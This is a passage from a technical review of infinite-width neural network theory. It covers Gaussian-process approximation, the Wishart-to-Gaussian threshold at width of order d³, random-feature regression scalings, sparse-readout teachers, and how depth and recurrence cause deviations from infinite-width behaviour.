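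In *Quantitative Gaussian approximation of randomly initialized deep neural networks*, Basteri and Trevisan (2022) bound the Wasserstein distance between the network's outputs on a fixed list of inputs and those of the Gaussian process. This distance is the typical amount by which one would have to move the network's outputs to turn them into the Gaussian process's. The bound adds a term of order 1/√k for each hidden layer, but its constant depends on the inputs, so we can't tell from the rate in k alone how fast n may grow.

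Eldan, Mikulincer and Schramm's *Non-asymptotic approximations of neural networks by Gaussian processes* (2021) compares the two random functions over the whole sphere, which removes n from the problem. The rate then depends on the activation function's degree if it is a polynomial, and on its smoothness otherwise.

These theorems concern networks before training. They can show that a width is large enough for kernel regression to be nearly optimal, but not that a smaller width gives the network an advantage.

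### When a Wishart matrix looks Gaussian

For a teacher with squared hidden units and equal readout weights, we can say sharply how wide it must be to approximate a Gaussian process. The teacher's output depends on its weights only through the d × d matrix S = (1/k) · Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ, which is called a Wishart matrix. In the Gaussian-process limit, a symmetric matrix with independent Gaussian entries replaces S, apart from a constant multiple of the identity. The teacher is therefore wide enough when the Wishart matrix is approximately Gaussian.

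The threshold is a width k of order d³. *Testing for high-dimensional geometry in random graphs* (2014) proves that, as k/d³ goes to infinity, every statistic of the suitably centred and scaled Wishart matrix has asymptotically the same distribution as for the Gaussian matrix. *De Finetti-Style Results for Wishart Matrices* (2021) reports that several proofs show the total variation distance between the two matrices' distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are perfectly distinguishable, tends to 0 for k much larger than d³ and to 1 for k much smaller. The result holds with or without the diagonal entries. The transition is smooth, because when k/d³ tends to a positive constant the distance takes a value in between, which Rácz and Richey calculated explicitly in *A smooth transition from Wishart to GOE* (2016).

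The question came from network analysis. *Basic models and questions in statistical network analysis* (2016) explains how the same threshold determines whether one can tell that a random graph's connections depend on hidden positions in space. A graph with d vertices and positions in k dimensions corresponds to a d × d Wishart matrix built from k vectors.

The exponent three comes from triangles. After centring and scaling, the entry in row a and column b is

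A_ab = (1/√k) · Σᵢ wᵢₐwᵢ_b.

Any two different entries are uncorrelated, but the product of the three entries around a triangle, A_ab·A_bc·A_ca, averages 1/√k instead of zero. Summed over the roughly d³/6 triangles, these products have a mean of about d³/(6√k) and a random fluctuation of about √(d³/6). The mean exceeds the fluctuation when k is below about d³/6.

To improve on a kernel, a student must use some entries of the matrix to predict others, which requires much more than this weak collective signal. The best simple predictor of A_ab from the rest of the matrix is proportional to the sum of A_ac·A_cb over c. When k is much larger than d, it explains about d/k of the variance of A_ab, which is 10 percent at k = 10d and 1 percent at k = 100d.

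Just below d²/2 examples and without noise, this estimate matches the relative gap between the optimal error and the kernel's minimum error in the formula of Maillard and colleagues. It matches at k = 10d and also at k = 2d, where the estimate is less reliable. For d = 10,000, a width of one million is therefore enough to bring the optimal error within about 1 percent of the kernel's minimum at this sample size. The width must be about a trillion for the Wishart matrix itself to look Gaussian.

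If the readout weights have random signs, as they do in the map, the triangle products largely cancel. The strongest signal then comes from loops of four entries, and the same kind of estimate gives a detection threshold near k = d² instead of d³.

### Frozen hidden units at every growth rate

The scalings have been completely mapped for networks whose hidden units stay fixed at random values. In *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*, Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024) calculated the limiting test error of ridge regression on k random features for all positive exponents κ and ν, with inputs uniform on a sphere.

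If k is much larger than n, the error equals that of kernel regression with infinitely many features. If k is much smaller, the error is the lowest that the k features can achieve with unlimited data. The smaller of κ and ν therefore determines which polynomial degrees the network learns. Without enough regularisation, the error also peaks near k = n. Earlier work had shown this peak only when k, n and d grow in proportion.

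For example, suppose d = 100 and a teacher with a single ReLU unit labels 100,000 examples, so that ν = 2.5. With 1,000 frozen units (κ = 1.5), the network learns only the linear part of the teacher, and its error is about 27 percent of the variance. With many more than 100,000 units, it also learns the quadratic part, and the error falls to about 3 percent. Adding more units does not help further, because the sample size is now the limit.

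These networks never do better than a fixed kernel, so every scaling is degenerate for them. The frozen network needs both k and n to be at least of order dᵐ to learn the degree-m part, whereas the matched map shows that the best network with trained hidden units can learn every degree at once when n is of order kd.

### Teachers with a few important units

The matched map assumes that the teacher spreads its output over all its hidden units. Nguyen and Barbier calculated what happens when it doesn't, with k proportional to d and n proportional to d². The results below are for an activation function without a quadratic part.

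| Readout weights | Recoverable units | Optimal error |
|---|---|---|
| all of similar size, enough data | proportional to d | constant |
| falling as 1/i | proportional to √d | proportional to 1/√d |
| falling exponentially | proportional to log d | proportional to (log d)/d |
| only a fixed number non-zero | fixed | proportional to 1/d |

For the last three kinds of teacher, the optimal error vanishes as d grows, even though n is only of order kd. The strongest units can already be recovered at n = d^1.5, so such a teacher is no longer equivalent to a linear model at that scaling, even if it has as many hidden units as inputs.

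A second hidden layer removes this early start. Nguyen and Barbier find that when the layer widths k₁ and k₂ are both proportional to d, the best student learns nothing nonlinear until n is of order k₁d, however uneven the readout weights are. This is probably because each unit in the random second layer mixes the outputs of all the first-layer units, so even a final output that depends on only one second-layer unit depends on the whole first layer. Once n is much larger than k₁d, the error is of order k₁d/n for every choice of readout weights.

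### Depth against width

All of these limits hold the number of layers fixed while the widths grow. If depth grows too, small deviations from the infinite-width theory can accumulate. For a ReLU network with L hidden layers of width k and no biases, the average of f⁴ at a single input is

3 · (1 + 5/k)^L

times the squared variance, whereas a Gaussian variable has 3. At width 1,000, the factor is 3.15 for 10 layers, 4.9 for 100 layers and about 440 for 1,000 layers. The output is therefore far from Gaussian once depth is comparable with width, even if both are large.

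Recurrent networks apply the same weight matrix at every step, and deviations accumulate sooner. Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, derived an exact formula for a recurrent network with linear units and complex Gaussian weights. In the infinite-width theory, the average squared size of a hidden unit's value stays at 1 at every step. At width k, after t = c√k steps, it instead approaches

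(2/c²) · sinh(c²/2).

For a width of 10,000, the exact formula gives 1.04 after 100 steps, 1.8 after 200, 9.9 after 300 and about 177 after 400. Infinite-width theory is accurate only while the number of steps is well below √k. If every step used a new random matrix, the average would stay at 1 at any depth, but individual networks would vary more around it as depth increased.

Gradients flowing backwards through the recurrent network grow by the same factor, which can also destabilise training. Real Gaussian weights give values at least as large as complex ones. In Seleznova's simulations with ReLU units, the values grew even faster, but there is no theory yet for nonlinear recurrent networks.
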